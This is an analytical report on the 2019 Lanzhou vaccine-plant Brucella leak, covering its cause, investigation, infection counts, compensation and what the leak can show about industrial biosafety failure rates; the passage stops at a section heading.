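# The 2019 Lanzhou brucellosis leak as evidence on industrial biosafety failure rates

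## What happened at the Lanzhou vaccine plant and what the investigation found

For four weeks in July and August 2019, a veterinary vaccine plant in Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu province in north-west China, accidentally vented gas containing live Brucella bacteria into the surrounding district. The plant, the Zhongmu Lanzhou Biological Pharmaceutical Factory, belongs to the state-controlled China Animal Husbandry Industry Co. The leak came to light in late November, when students at a neighbouring research institute began testing positive for Brucella antibodies, a sign of exposure. A year later the city government reported that 10,528 people had tested positive.

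Officials named the plant, the fault and the dates of the accident, which is unusual and helps anyone estimating how often industrial biological facilities fail. They published much less about why the fault happened.

### The bacterium and the vaccine

Brucella is a genus of bacteria that infects sheep, cattle, goats, pigs and dogs. People usually catch it by handling infected animal tissue or consuming unpasteurised dairy products. The disease it causes, brucellosis, brings recurring fever, joint pain, headaches and exhaustion. It rarely kills, but chronic cases are hard to cure and can damage fertility. According to Sixth Tone's *96 Chinese Veterinary Researchers Infected With Brucellosis*, the only known person-to-person transmission is from nursing mothers to their babies. A Brucella leak therefore infects people who breathe it in but spreads little further unless it reaches livestock.

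In *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) put the infectious dose of Brucella at only 10 to 100 organisms when inhaled as an aerosol, meaning droplets or particles small enough to drift in air. They also rank brucellosis as the most important bacterial infection that people acquire in laboratories.

Only live, weakened strains of Brucella have protected livestock (Vives-Soto, Puerta-García and colleagues, 2024, *What risk do Brucella vaccines pose to humans?*). The vaccine strain causes a limited infection that imitates the natural one, and the animal becomes immune. The manufacturer therefore has to grow live Brucella in bulk in fermentation tanks. The Lanzhou plant had approval for two strains, A19 and S2. Chinese vets use A19 in cattle and have given S2 to sheep and goats since 1971.

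The vaccine strains are weakened for use in livestock and are much milder than wild Brucella, but they can still make people ill. Vives-Soto and colleagues note that no country now licenses a Brucella vaccine for humans. They cite a 1962 trial in which 4 of 16 volunteers who received S19, the parent strain of A19, had "undesirable sequelae". By contrast, Soviet doctors ran a trial of S19 among 3 million workers in the livestock and food industries and reported a high safety rate. The evidence on S2 comes from Gansu itself, where Liu and colleagues describe a sheep vaccination campaign in late 2016. Afterwards, 51 of 206 animal-health workers tested positive, and 48 of those 51 had fatigue and sweating.

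### How the bacteria got out

Gansu's health and agriculture authorities and the Lanzhou city government issued the official account on 26 December 2019 as a joint notice with a set of questions and answers. Huanqiu's *甘肃通报兰州兽研所布病事件* (2019) reproduces it in full.

From 24 July to 20 August 2019, the Lanzhou plant used expired disinfectant while making Brucella vaccine. The plant grew the bacteria in aerated tanks, and the disinfectant was supposed to kill any bacteria carried out in droplets of broth in the waste gas. The gas left the tanks incompletely sterilised, and the droplets formed an aerosol containing live bacteria. The prevailing wind was a light south-easterly breeze of force 2 to 3, and the Lanzhou Veterinary Research Institute was downwind. People there inhaled the bacteria or took them in through mucous membranes.

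Caixin's *A Year On, a Quieter Outbreak Still Sickens Thousands in Northwest China* (2020), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine, places the institute less than 500 metres north of the plant. That roughly fits a south-easterly wind, which blows towards the north-west, given that the wind direction is an average over four weeks.

The official account attributes the leak to a single lapse, the use of expired disinfectant, and describes no burst pipe or equipment breakdown. Officials mentioned no filter or second treatment step after the disinfectant, and no routine test for live bacteria in the exhaust. Either the plant had no such backup or the backup also failed, and which of these happened affects how likely a similar leak would be at other plants.

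Officials also did not explain why the exposure stopped on 20 August, even though the vaccine workshop stayed open until 7 December. Presumably the workshop started using a fresh supply of disinfectant or a production run ended. One resident in Caixin's investigation bought a home near the plant in 2017, moved in only in October 2019, and still tested positive. This person may have visited during the summer or been exposed to Brucella elsewhere. A single case cannot overturn the official dates, but officials have not published the production records that would resolve the question.

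### Discovery and investigation

Laboratory mice were the first suspected source. Students at the institute told Caixin that in mid-November a researcher had found some laboratory mice infected with Brucella, and that two students on the project then tested positive. The official chronology begins on 28 November, with two antibody-positive students in the foot-and-mouth disease team, and four by the next day. Tests on the rest of the team found more positives, and worried students from across the institute went to hospitals on their own initiative. In early December, with the count of positives at 96, Sixth Tone reported that the institute had closed the affected laboratories and that the source was still unclear.

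The plant's Brucella workshop stopped production on 7 December, 19 days before the public learned that the plant was involved. By the afternoon of 25 December, the institute's students and staff had given 671 blood samples, of which 181 (27%) were positive. Only one of the 181 people had symptoms, according to the notice. The first positive test came 100 days after the exposure ended.

Laboratory animals were a reasonable first guess at a veterinary institute, but one of its researchers told Caixin that people who never went near animals were also testing positive. The national health and agriculture ministries sent more than 40 experts to join provincial and city specialists. At both the institute and the plant, they examined safety procedures, equipment maintenance, stocks of bacteria, and how staff collected, stored and destroyed samples. They tested the institute's animals to check whether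 mice were the source, and the staff canteen to check whether food was. The institute had kept blood serum taken from its postgraduates at enrolment since 2016, so the team could check whether students already had antibodies when they arrived. Finally, they took samples from the plant's surroundings and from people connected with the plant.

The experts reported no evidence that infected laboratory animals had caused the cluster. That wording does not rule out the students' story, since mice breathing the same air could have caught the same bacteria. Officials gave no results for the canteen, the stored serum or the plant's surroundings, only the experts' overall conclusion.

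Some of the better evidence is in the answers at the end of the notice. Thirteen people in Heilongjiang, a province in China's far north-east, had tested positive, and all thirteen had worked at the institute for a short time in August. At Lanzhou University 22 of 3,365 tests were positive, and six of those people had spent time at the institute in July. Because these visitors were at the institute for only a few weeks, their results show when the exposure happened. Their results cannot show whether the source was the plant or the institute, because they were at the institute. The later positives among neighbours are better evidence on that question, as is a laboratory result that Vives-Soto and colleagues describe, in which a genetic test specific to A19 found that strain in patients' samples.

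The strain responsible is not quite settled. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had published which of the plant's two vaccines was responsible, but their table lists the event under S2. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues name A19 in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026). The genetic test makes A19 more likely. Both strains came from the same workshop, so the uncertainty hardly affects the finding that the plant was the source, though it matters more for understanding what the infection did to people.

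### A clean inspection record

In the notice, officials also defended the plant's history. It was one of China's oldest makers of veterinary vaccines and a designated supplier for the state's compulsory vaccination programmes. Its production licence was valid, and it had been through nine acceptance inspections under good manufacturing practice (the quality rules for making medicines), including re-inspections and inspections after building work. Every batch of live Brucella vaccine since 2016 had been approved for release. Inspectors took five batches for extra checks in 2019, and all five passed.

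None of these checks prevented the exhaust failure, even though anyone judging the plant by its paperwork in early 2019 would have rated it safe. A batch test covers only the vaccine, which can be the right strain at the right strength even if exhaust from the tank where it grew carries live bacteria out of the building. A site inspection is more likely to catch such a failure, but an inspector sees the plant only on the day of the visit, and whether someone reads the expiry date on a container in late July depends on daily routine.

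### The forecast and what followed

The experts called the leak an isolated accident and a single exposure over a short period. In answer to a published question about how many people around the plant might test positive, they said the number would not be large, because the wind had been light, the aerosol could drift only a limited distance, and the dose reaching any one person was low.

The authorities' own figures already gave reason to doubt their forecast. More than a quarter of the samples from the institute were positive, and the institute was no closer to the plant than many homes. Caixin's *Fear of Brucellosis Outbreak Drains Holiday Cheer in Lanzhou* (2020), published a week after the notice, reported eight residential communities with more than 10,000 people within 500 metres. If the institute's rate had held for 10,000 neighbours, about 2,700 would have been positive. This estimate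 is crude, since many of those people lived upwind, but officials could have made it on the day of the forecast. Caixin's investigation later found that by the end of February 2020 the authorities had tested about 20,000 people and confirmed more than 3,000 positives.

They did not publish that result, but Caixin reported it on 14 September 2020. The next day the city's health commission confirmed 3,245 infections, up from the 203 officials had acknowledged in late 2019. The total rose to 10,528 on 3 December, after much wider testing, but that figure does not show how many of the infections the leak caused.

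The medical reassurances have also held up poorly. Officials said that a small dose of the vaccine strain would leave the body in three to six months without harming health, and that people without symptoms needed no treatment. When Caixin interviewed 40 antibody-positive residents a year after the leak, nearly half still had symptoms. That is weak evidence on its own, because people in pain are more likely to talk to a reporter and joint pain has many causes. Doctors disagreed about severity. An infectious disease specialist who advised residents had seen only mild cases, while a doctor at another hospital described about 100 admissions in late December, all with fairly severe symptoms.

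The timing of the notice did harm, whichever account was closer to the truth. Infectious disease doctors told Caixin that brucellosis is very likely curable within six months of infection, and more than four of those months had passed before the notice. One shopkeeper, who had fever and crippling joint pain from September, was treated for arthritis for months. The shopkeeper tested positive in January but was not diagnosed with brucellosis until March, when the disease was already chronic.

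Caixin's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Leak Claims More Than 10,000 Victims* (2020) goes further and states that the company initially covered up the leak while local authorities downplayed it. The downplaying is easy to document from the forecast and from the test results that stayed unpublished for half a year. The cover-up is harder to assess because Caixin asserts it in a single clause, without saying who at the company knew about the leak or when. Managers may have known in August and chosen to delay disclosing it. If they found out in December along with everyone else, the plant had no means of noticing that it was releasing live bacteria, which is arguably more worrying for other plants.

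### Penalties and compensation

The plant lost its licence to produce Brucella vaccine on 13 January 2020 and its approvals for the S2 and A19 products two days later, according to Global Times' *More than 3,000 people test positive for Brucellosis in Lanzhou* (2020). Regulators cancelled seven product approvals in all for the workshop. Wang's *Bacteria infects 6,620 after faulty disinfection* (2020) reported that eight staff members, including the head of the plant, received punishments ranging from Communist Party warnings to removal from their posts. The company demolished the workshop in October 2020. The rest of the plant was still there a month later, when the deputy mayor promised to push for moving it out of the city, according to Global Times' *Eight people punished for Lanzhou brucellosis incident that so far infects 6,620* (2020).

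The company set aside its first 10 million yuan for compensation in September 2020, more than a year after the leak. Most victims stood to receive at most 7,571 yuan, or $1,115, according to Caixin's *Most Infection Victims in Factory Negligence Case to Get $1,115 or Less* (2020). This was a one-off payment, and Sixth Tone's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Patients to Receive Payouts From Factory* reports that anyone who signed gave up further claims against the company. By comparison, after infected goats gave 28 people brucellosis at a Heilongjiang university in 2011, the university offered each affected student around 61,000 yuan.

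By the end of November, 3,244 people had signed, for a total of 24.17 million yuan, or about 7,450 yuan each. The company had raised its pledge from 30 million to 80 million yuan. That comes to about 7,600 yuan for each of 10,528 people, so the increase seems to reflect the rising count rather than a more generous rate. A supplementary agreement improved the terms by committing the plant to lifelong health care for affected residents and further payment for any later disability or death caused by the leak. Residents worried about how anyone would prove that the leak was the cause. In December, Global Times, citing Red Star News, reported that more than 600 infected people were joining a group lawsuit.

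The parent company lost 1.68 billion yuan of market value on the day the city confirmed the first 3,245 positives, according to Caixin's *Northwest China's Lanzhou Finally Recognizes Extent of Last Year's Brucellosis Outbreak* (2020). That loss was 21 times the total compensation pledge.

### What officials never published

No full technical report on the accident has appeared. The public does not know which disinfectant the plant used, how long ago it had expired, or how effective it still was. No one has released an estimate of how many bacteria escaped, or measurements of the aerosol at any distance from the plant. National and provincial disease-control staff sampled the area and found no Brucella, but Wang's report of this dates from November 2020 and gives no sampling date, so it is weak evidence about the air in August 2019. Liu and colleagues note that details of the patients' condition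 remained unpublished, and Dhawan and colleagues make the same complaint about official clinical data.

The most important missing fact for estimating a failure rate is whether the plant's staff had used expired disinfectant before. The plant's disinfection logs and purchasing records would show this, but officials called the event isolated without releasing them. Any earlier use might have gone unnoticed because the wind blew in a different direction that winter or because nobody who was infected took a test.

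## Counting the infections that the leak caused

The leak probably infected between 9,000 and 10,100 of the 10,528 people who had tested positive by 30 November 2020. That range assumes the official count is accurate, which an odd jump in the last month of testing gives some reason to doubt. The early November count, which has a better documented counting rule, supports a more cautious estimate of 5,400 to 6,300. The number of infected people who fell ill is far less certain, as the available samples are compatible with anything from about 50 to about 5,000.

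### What a positive test means

A positive antibody test does not show when a person was exposed to Brucella, or whether they ever became ill. China's criteria for diagnosing brucellosis, in the National Health Commission's *Diagnosis for brucellosis* (2019), came into force three weeks before the leak began. Zhou, Huang and colleagues applied them to workers at a vaccine plant in Chongqing in *Outbreak of occupational Brucella infection caused by live attenuated Brucella vaccine* (2022). A suspected case had at least two of four symptoms (prolonged fever, sweating, fatigue and joint pain) and no other disease that explained them. A confirmed case also had antibodies that still reacted in blood serum diluted a hundredfold. A person with antibodies but no symptoms counted as having a latent infection.

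Officials in Lanzhou said in December 2019 that the people who tested positive for antibodies were not brucellosis patients. Few were ever formally diagnosed. Of the 40 positive residents Caixin interviewed, nearly half had symptoms but only two had a formal diagnosis. Under the criteria Zhou and colleagues used, a positive resident with fatigue and joint pain should count as a confirmed case unless doctors find another cause. Residents told Caixin that doctors seemed reluctant to diagnose brucellosis, especially after Covid-19 arrived. The number of formal diagnoses is therefore a poor measure of how many people were ill.

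### The jump in November 2020

The city published three main counts. Sixth Tone's *Over 3,200 People Test Positive for Brucellosis in Gansu, Officials Say* (2020) gives the mid-September count and the result of the first screening, in which 4,646 people tested positive. Retesting confirmed 3,245 of them. The early November figures come from Kerala Kaumudi (2020), and the final figures come from Vives-Soto and colleagues.

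| Date (2020) | People tested | Positive | Share positive | Share positive among those newly tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | 21,847 | 3,245 | 14.9% | – |
| Early November | 55,725 | 6,620 | 11.9% | 10.0% |
| 30 November | 68,571 | 10,528 | 15.4% | 30.4% |

The 30% in the last step is strange. It is close to the rate at the research institute and three times the rate in the previous step.

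The city attributed this to wider testing. According to China Daily's *6,620 brucella cases confirmed in NW China, compensation allocated* (2020), the city had tested 97.5% of the population of Yanchang Road, the subdistrict around the plant, by early November. The later tests therefore mostly reached other people, whom Caixin lists as workers, temporary residents, and people who had once lived or worked there. Some of them may have spent the summer of 2019 very close to the plant. The company was also paying compensation by then, which gave former residents who suspected an infection a reason to come back for a test. Both effects would raise the rate, but they seem unlikely to have tripled it.

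A backlog could also produce the jump. Jo's *Over 6,000 Cases of Brucella Cluster Infection in Lanzhou, China* reports that the 6,620 included only people whose positive results were confirmed by retesting at provincial level. The city had tested almost 34,000 people in about seven weeks, and the retests may have fallen behind. In that case, some of the positives announced on 3 December came from people who gave blood before early November. Pooling everyone tested after mid-September gives 7,283 positives among 46,724 people, or 15.6%, which is close to the earlier 14.9%.

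The more troubling possibility is that the city began to count people who had tested positive only at the first screening. In September there were 1.43 screening positives for every confirmed case. At that ratio, the 6,620 cases confirmed in early November would correspond to about 9,480 screening positives. The rest of the month would then have added only about 1,050, or 8% of the people newly tested, which also looks ordinary.

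No source states the rule behind the 10,528 or reports that the rule changed. Global Times' *10,528 residents test positive for brucellosis in Lanzhou after Brucella leakage* (2020) counts 79,357 tests on 68,671 people (the other sources print 68,571), so the city ran more than 10,000 repeat tests, but it is unclear who was retested. A backlog seems more likely than a looser rule, because the company was compensating people based on these results, but the published figures fit either explanation.

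### Subtracting the background

Some people in Lanzhou would have had Brucella antibodies even without the leak, because livestock farming is common in Gansu. The number of infections the leak caused is roughly the number of people who tested positive minus the number expected to test positive without the leak, which is the background rate times the number of people tested.

The official notice in Huanqiu contains two possible background rates. At Lanzhou University, 0.65% of tests were positive in December 2019. That rate implies about 450 positives among 68,571 people without the leak. Among high-risk groups in the city's Chengguan district, such as people who raise or slaughter livestock, 2.24% were positive in 2018, which implies about 1,540. Subtracting these estimates from the 10,528 positives leaves roughly 10,100 and 9,000, respectively. The same calculation for the early November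 count leaves about 6,300 and 5,400.

Neither group closely resembles the residents of Yanchang Road. Students are young and have had less time to be exposed to the bacterium, so 0.65% may be too low, although the six positives with links to the institute were arguably infected by the leak. The 2.24% is probably too high for ordinary city dwellers. A survey of the whole province in 1970–72 found a rate between the two, 1.35%. Background infection alone could explain the final count only if the district's residents had a rate nearly seven times that of its livestock workers.

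The subtraction also removes false positives, because the university's 0.65% already includes any that the test produces. This works only if laboratories used the same rule for counting a positive result in both groups. If the final count included unconfirmed screening results, the background figure would be too small.

Self-selection is less of a problem for a count of positives than for an estimated infection rate. Testing was voluntary in the first weeks, and worried people and close neighbours presumably came first. Caixin described queues stretching tens of metres outside one hospital laboratory, and one man in the queue lived less than 100 metres from the factory gate. Projecting the early volunteers' rate onto the whole district would have been a mistake, but a count of actual positives requires no projection, and by November the city had tested nearly everyone in the subdistrict anyway.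 At the institute, the first people tested were only slightly more likely to be positive than those who followed. The Financial Express reported 96 positives among the first 317 people, or 30%, and a rate of 24% among the next 354 samples.

An undercount may be the larger error. The official notice said that antibodies to the vaccine strain usually start to decline after three to six months, and most of the autumn tests took place more than a year after the exposure. Vives-Soto and colleagues describe ten veterinary staff in Turkey who became antibody-positive during a vaccination campaign with a different strain. All ten tested negative six months later. If many infected people in Lanzhou lost their antibodies as quickly, the city missed them and the leak infected more than 10,100 people, though there is no good way to estimate how many more.

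### Why the surge points to the leak

In 2022 the brucellosis researcher Georgios Pappas argued against the idea that wider testing had simply uncovered old infections. Dhawan and colleagues repeat most of his argument. Lanzhou had never been a centre of brucellosis within Gansu, and surveys of high-risk people in China's endemic provinces had found low rates of antibodies, so thousands of unnoticed infections in the city were unlikely. Pappas added that officials had attributed the cases to the leak, presumably after testing for the particular strain. This point is weak, because nobody has published evidence that laboratories checked the strain in more than a sample of patients.

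Pappas also compared the Lanzhou count with the 1,500 to 1,600 cases that Gansu reports in a typical year. That comparison exaggerates the surge, because reported cases are a poor measure of infection. A survey of the province's laboratories, *2018-2022年甘肃省医疗卫生机构布鲁氏菌病检测能力现状调查分析*, found that county-level institutions in the areas it covered ran 55 confirmatory tests in 2018 and 13,465 in 2022. Gansu's reported incidence rose almost in step with the testing, from 5.77 to 20.03 per 100,000 over the same period, so more testing clearly finds more brucellosis in the province.

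Better surveillance cannot explain the difference in antibody rates between the institute and the university, because laboratories tested both groups in the same city and the same month. At the institute, 27% of samples were positive, about forty times the 0.65% at the university.

### How many people fell ill

The best support for the official view that the leak did little harm comes from the institute, where only one of the 181 people who tested positive had symptoms. People there were tested because they worked or studied at the institute, not because they were ill. But the figure is from December, more than three months after the exposure, and may leave out anyone who had a fever in September and recovered. Some students also told Caixin that a record of the infection could bar them from veterinary and livestock jobs, which gave them a motive not to report symptoms.

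Caixin's interviews show that more than one or two people had lasting symptoms, but they cannot be used to estimate how common those symptoms were. People who talk to a reporter are a biased sample, and there was no comparison group of uninfected neighbours.

The institute's rate implies that about 50 of the roughly 9,500 infected people had symptoms, while the interview rate implies nearly 5,000. By the end of November 2020, four hospitals had treated more than 1,600 people free of charge, about 15% of everyone who tested positive. This is the closest figure to a count of the ill, but it is imprecise because some people without symptoms asked for antibiotics as a precaution, and others with symptoms stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic.

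Data on other groups exposed to vaccine strains do not narrow the range much. The figures below come from Huanqiu, Zhou and colleagues, and Vives-Soto and colleagues.

| Group | Vaccine strain | Antibody-positive | With symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute, Lanzhou | Probably A19 | 181 | 1 |
| Vaccine plant, Chongqing | A19 and S2 | 61 | 0 |
| Vaccine plant, Spain (2022 study) | Mainly Rev.1 | 47 | 0 |
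| Veterinary staff, Turkey | Rev.1 | 10 | 2 |
| Vaccine plants, Argentina | S19 | 21 | 15 |
| Vaccine plant, Gerona, Spain (1987 study) | Rev.1 | 28 | 22 |
| Sheep vaccinators, Tianzhu, Gansu | S2 | 51 | 48 |

Investigators found no illness from Rev.1 at one Spanish plant but found illness in most of the infected workers at another, so the strain alone does not determine the outcome. Dose and route of exposure probably matter a good deal, as does how thoroughly the investigators looked for symptoms. Chongqing is the closest match to Lanzhou by strain, and investigators there tested all 140 employees and found nobody ill. But those employees were working adults, while the Lanzhou leak also reached children, elderly people and at least one pregnant woman.

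Pappas reported that nearly 10% of the early Lanzhou patients had inflammation of the testicles, and that most had fatigue and sweating. The 10% figure should be dropped because it almost certainly comes from the infected Tianzhu vaccinators. Liu and colleagues report the same combination of symptoms among those vaccinators, five of whom (9.8%) had swollen testicles. The figure also cannot describe the first Lanzhou cluster if only one of its 181 members had any symptoms.

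### Which strain escaped

Pappas named S2 as the strain, while Dhawan and colleagues name A19. They disagree less than this suggests, because Dhawan and colleagues cite a correction that Pappas published in 2023. Pappas was also the academic editor of the review by Vives-Soto and colleagues, which lists the Lanzhou outbreak under A19.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2021) developed the genetic test that detected A19 in patients' samples and reported it in *Combined nucleic acid assays for diagnosis of A19 vaccine‐caused human brucellosis*. They compared the genomes of A19 and a wild strain and based the test on a sequence unique to A19. In their abstract, they mention "the outbreak patients" but don't say where the outbreak took place.

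Vives-Soto and colleagues take it to be Lanzhou, and the timing supports this, because the paper appeared online in July 2020, before the Chongqing outbreak came to light that December. Zhiguo Liu's team searched for clusters of vaccine-strain infection in China between 2006 and 2019 and found only three. The vaccine in the Tianzhu cluster was S2, and the suspected sources of a 2011 cluster in Inner Mongolia were S2 and field work with livestock. Lanzhou was the only one with a known link to A19. A19 therefore very likely infected at least some of the Lanzhou patients, though the test cannot rule out that S2 escaped as well.

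### Two claims to correct

Nothing published supports the claim by Dhawan and colleagues that transmission in Lanzhou "continued for at least 12 months". Officials dated the release to four weeks in July and August 2019, and Caixin found no evidence that people infected one another. The count kept rising because the city kept testing for at least 12 months, and an antibody test in November 2020 cannot show when a person was infected. A small amount of later transmission is possible, because Vives-Soto and colleagues mention that the contamination reached some animals, which then infected people, but give no number for these cases.

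Dhawan and colleagues call the leak the largest and longest recorded outbreak of laboratory origin, ahead of the H1N1 influenza of 1977. Pappas had put "largest" in a title with a question mark and conceded that nothing could surpass the 1977 precedent. The H1N1 virus had stopped circulating in people about twenty years before it reappeared in north-east China in May 1977, nearly identical to strains from around 1950, and then spread around the world. Dhawan and colleagues attribute its return to an accidental release during laboratory work. If they are right, that accident infected far more people than the Lanzhou leak.

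Lanzhou is probably the largest documented case of a facility infecting people directly through the air, without person-to-person spread. It was not the deadliest leak, since sources report no deaths there, while anthrax that escaped from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people.

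## Estimating a failure rate from the leak

The published figures on Lanzhou are not enough to calculate how often such plants fail. They cover one accident, but not how many plants could have had one or how many years those plants ran without one. The calculation is still worth going through because a single dramatic leak is easy to quote as if it were a rate.

### From one accident to a rate

A failure rate is a number of events divided by the amount of operation in which they could have happened. For plants and laboratories the usual unit is the facility-year, which is one facility operating for one year. The procedure has six steps:

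1. Define the event. For Lanzhou a sensible choice is a community release, meaning an escape that exposes people or animals outside the facility. The four weeks of contaminated exhaust count as one event, however many thousands of people they infected.
2. Choose the class of facilities, using features that someone could have written down before the accident.
3. Count every event in that class over a fixed period, including the obscure ones.
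4. Count the facility-years, including those of plants that never made the news and plants that have since closed.
5. Correct for events that nobody reported. If only a fraction *p* of events come to light, divide the observed rate by *p*.
6. State the uncertainty, which is very large when the count is one.

Suppose that ten plants each made live Brucella vaccine for 20 years and that the Lanzhou leak was the only release into a community. The failure rate would be one release in 200 facility-years, or 0.5% per plant per year.

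If releases are independent and equally likely in every year, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The exact 95% interval for the expected number of releases runs from *L* to *U*. If the expected number were *L*, the chance of seeing at least one release would be 2.5%, so 1 − e^(−*L*) = 0.025 and *L* is about 0.025. If it were *U*, the chance of seeing one release or none would be 2.5%, so e^(−*U*)(1 + *U*) = 0.025 and *U* is about 5.57. Dividing both by 200 gives a range of about 0.013% to 2.8% a year, with the top 220 times the bottom.

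| Hypothetical facility-years | Rate from one event, per year | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 0.05% to 11% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.013% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0025% to 0.56% |

The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for possible errors in the count of facility-years or releases that went unnoticed. If only one release in five was detected, the estimate for 200 facility-years would rise to 2.5%, with an interval of 0.06% to 14%.

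The definition of a failure can affect the estimate even more than the number of facility-years. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, the US Centers for Disease Control received 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010. Eleven of them involved a laboratory-acquired infection, and none of those infections spread to anyone else. The number of failures is therefore 639, 11 or zero, depending on whether a failure means a reported release, an infection or onward transmission.

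Which incidents get reported depends on the reporting rules. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (2019) compares two US reporting systems. One requires laboratories to report every spill, while the other exempts spills that occur inside a safety cabinet or while the worker is wearing suitable protection.

### The missing count of plants

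The ten plants and 20 years in the example are invented. Nobody can calculate the real rate without knowing how many plants make live Brucella vaccine and how many years each has operated.

The medical literature is a poor source for that count. Vives-Soto and colleagues searched it for people infected by vaccine strains and found accident reports from two factories, in Lanzhou and in Gerona, Spain. A factory shows up in such a search only when somebody there is infected or takes part in a study. Zhou and colleagues report that another plant, in Chongqing, began making Brucella vaccine in 2015. That gives six facility-years by the end of 2020, but the plant came to notice only because its workers tested positive.

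Chinese regulators approve each vaccine product separately, so they presumably have a list of every plant licensed to make A19 or S2, with dates. Publishing that list would improve the estimate more than any further detail about the accident.

### Choosing the class after the accident

A full count of plants would still leave the estimate biased, because the only reason to single out Brucella vaccine plants is that one of them leaked. Suppose there are 20 kinds of biological plant, each with 200 facility-years of operation and a true release rate of 0.1% a year. The expected number of releases is then 0.2 for each kind, and by chance about 18% of the kinds, or three or four, would have had at least one. An analyst who calculates the rate for one of those kinds because of its accident will get 0.5% a year or more, at least five times the true rate. The other 16 or 17 kinds would give an estimate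 of zero, but it goes uncalculated because no accident draws attention to them.

The bias gets worse as the class gets narrower. The Lanzhou plant may be the only member of the class of Chinese plants that make A19, rely on a chemical disinfectant for their exhaust and stand within 500 metres of a research institute.

Pooling all 20 kinds would remove the bias in this example, since the expected total is four releases in 4,000 facility-years, or 0.1% a year. In reality the kinds differ, so a pooled rate would be less informative about Brucella plants. Another remedy is to use Lanzhou to choose the class, then count only what happened after August 2019. This also avoids the bias, but the data accumulate slowly. Ten plants would have only about 70 facility-years by now, and even no releases in that time would be compatible with a rate of up to about 4% a year.

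### The closest comparison accidents

A wider class would cover sites that grow or handle large amounts of dangerous pathogens and have to treat their waste air and water. The details below come from Dhawan and colleagues for Sverdlovsk, Vives-Soto and colleagues for Gerona, Zhou and colleagues for Chongqing, and Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, for the Pirbright site in England.

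| Site | What went wrong | Infected | Public exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 (anthrax) | Staff removed a clogged exhaust filter and did not replace it | 96 people, of whom 66 died, by the Soviet count | Yes |
| Gerona, Spain, reported 1987 (Brucella) | Ventilation failed | 28 of 164 workers | No known cases |
| Pirbright, England, 2007 (foot-and-mouth virus) | A damaged wastewater pipe leaked | Livestock | Yes, through animals off the site |
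| Lanzhou, China, 2019 (Brucella) | Expired disinfectant left live bacteria in the exhaust | Probably more than 9,000 people | Yes |
| Chongqing, China, 2020 (Brucella) | Workers handled bacteria in the open, with poor protection | 61 of 140 workers, none ill | No known cases |

At Sverdlovsk, Pirbright and Lanzhou, the systems that treat or remove waste failed, and the pathogen escaped in the air or water. Garbuglia and colleagues describe a similar case at a Belgian vaccine plant, which released poliovirus into wastewater in 2014. Production can continue normally while these systems are failing, as it did for several hours at Sverdlovsk and for four weeks at Lanzhou. Before the leak at Sverdlovsk, workers had complained of clogged filters and neglected maintenance.

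The Chongqing plant is the most informative comparison because it made the same two vaccine strains as the Lanzhou plant. The bacteria had spread widely indoors, and 59 of 67 samples from the production areas tested positive for Brucella DNA. But the plant filtered its exhaust and steam-sterilised its wastewater, so the investigators judged the risk to neighbours to be fairly low. There is some doubt about that judgement, because they tested the employees but not the neighbours, and 2 of 12 samples from outside the production areas were positive.

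The Lanzhou leak seems to have infected far more people outside the plant than inside it. Vives-Soto and colleagues cite an early count of 8 infections among plant workers, 213 at the institute and 2,500 among nearby residents. If the plant tested its workers properly, its indoor precautions were working while its exhaust treatment was not. A good record of worker safety would then be weak evidence about the risk to the public.

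These accidents are a useful guide to how plants fail, but they cannot give a failure rate because the list leaves out all the years in which similar plants ran safely. It also mixes a Soviet weapons facility with modern vaccine makers.

Even the number of events is debatable. At Chongqing, 101 of 160 routine blood tests on high-risk staff between 2015 and 2020 were positive, so the outbreak reported in December 2020 may have been going on for years. And if live pathogens left in a finished product count as a release, the class should include Cutter Laboratories in California. In 1955 it sold polio vaccine containing live virus, which severely paralysed 164 people and killed 10.

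### What the accident datasets count

Researchers have compiled much longer lists, but each counts something different. Dhawan and colleagues list 70 accidental leaks from 1901 to 2024, or a little more than one every two years worldwide. They say in the abstract that all 70 led to outbreaks in the wider public, but in the text they find community cases in only 56, so 56 is the number to use for community releases.

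People often misquote *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023), which found 309 infected people, described in 94 reports, and counted 16 escapes separately. Garbuglia and colleagues cite this as "309 incidents" that include the escapes. That greatly inflates the number of accidents, since a single *Salmonella* outbreak among students and laboratory staff in the United States accounts for 109 of the 309 people.

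The same outbreak distorts the review's best-known finding, that procedural errors caused 69.3% of infections. That figure is a share of infected people, half of whom had *Salmonella* Typhimurium. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 150 of those 154 cases to procedural errors. Excluding all 154 lowers the share to about 41% (64 of 155 people). The 69.3% therefore cannot be used as the share of accidents caused by human error, and still less as the share for vaccine plants, where only 22 of the 309 infections occurred.

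*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events involving pathogens that could be used as weapons or need similar safeguards. The list includes deliberate attacks, missing samples and exposures that infected nobody. It ends three years before the Lanzhou leak. Its criteria exclude ordinary laboratory-acquired brucellosis as too limited in impact, although it includes a few single *Brucella* infections.

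Adding these lists together would count some accidents two or three times and still not provide a denominator. The denominator is roughly known for research laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues cite counts of 43, 69 and 110 for laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment, and there is no comprehensive international registry to check them against. The highest count is about 2.5 times the lowest, which is a small difference compared with the Poisson interval for a single event. But these counts don't show how many veterinary vaccine plants there are. Garbuglia and colleagues also list Lanzhou as an outbreak at the research institute, so anyone who used their review to count laboratory accidents would misclassify the leak.

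### Rates that do have a denominator

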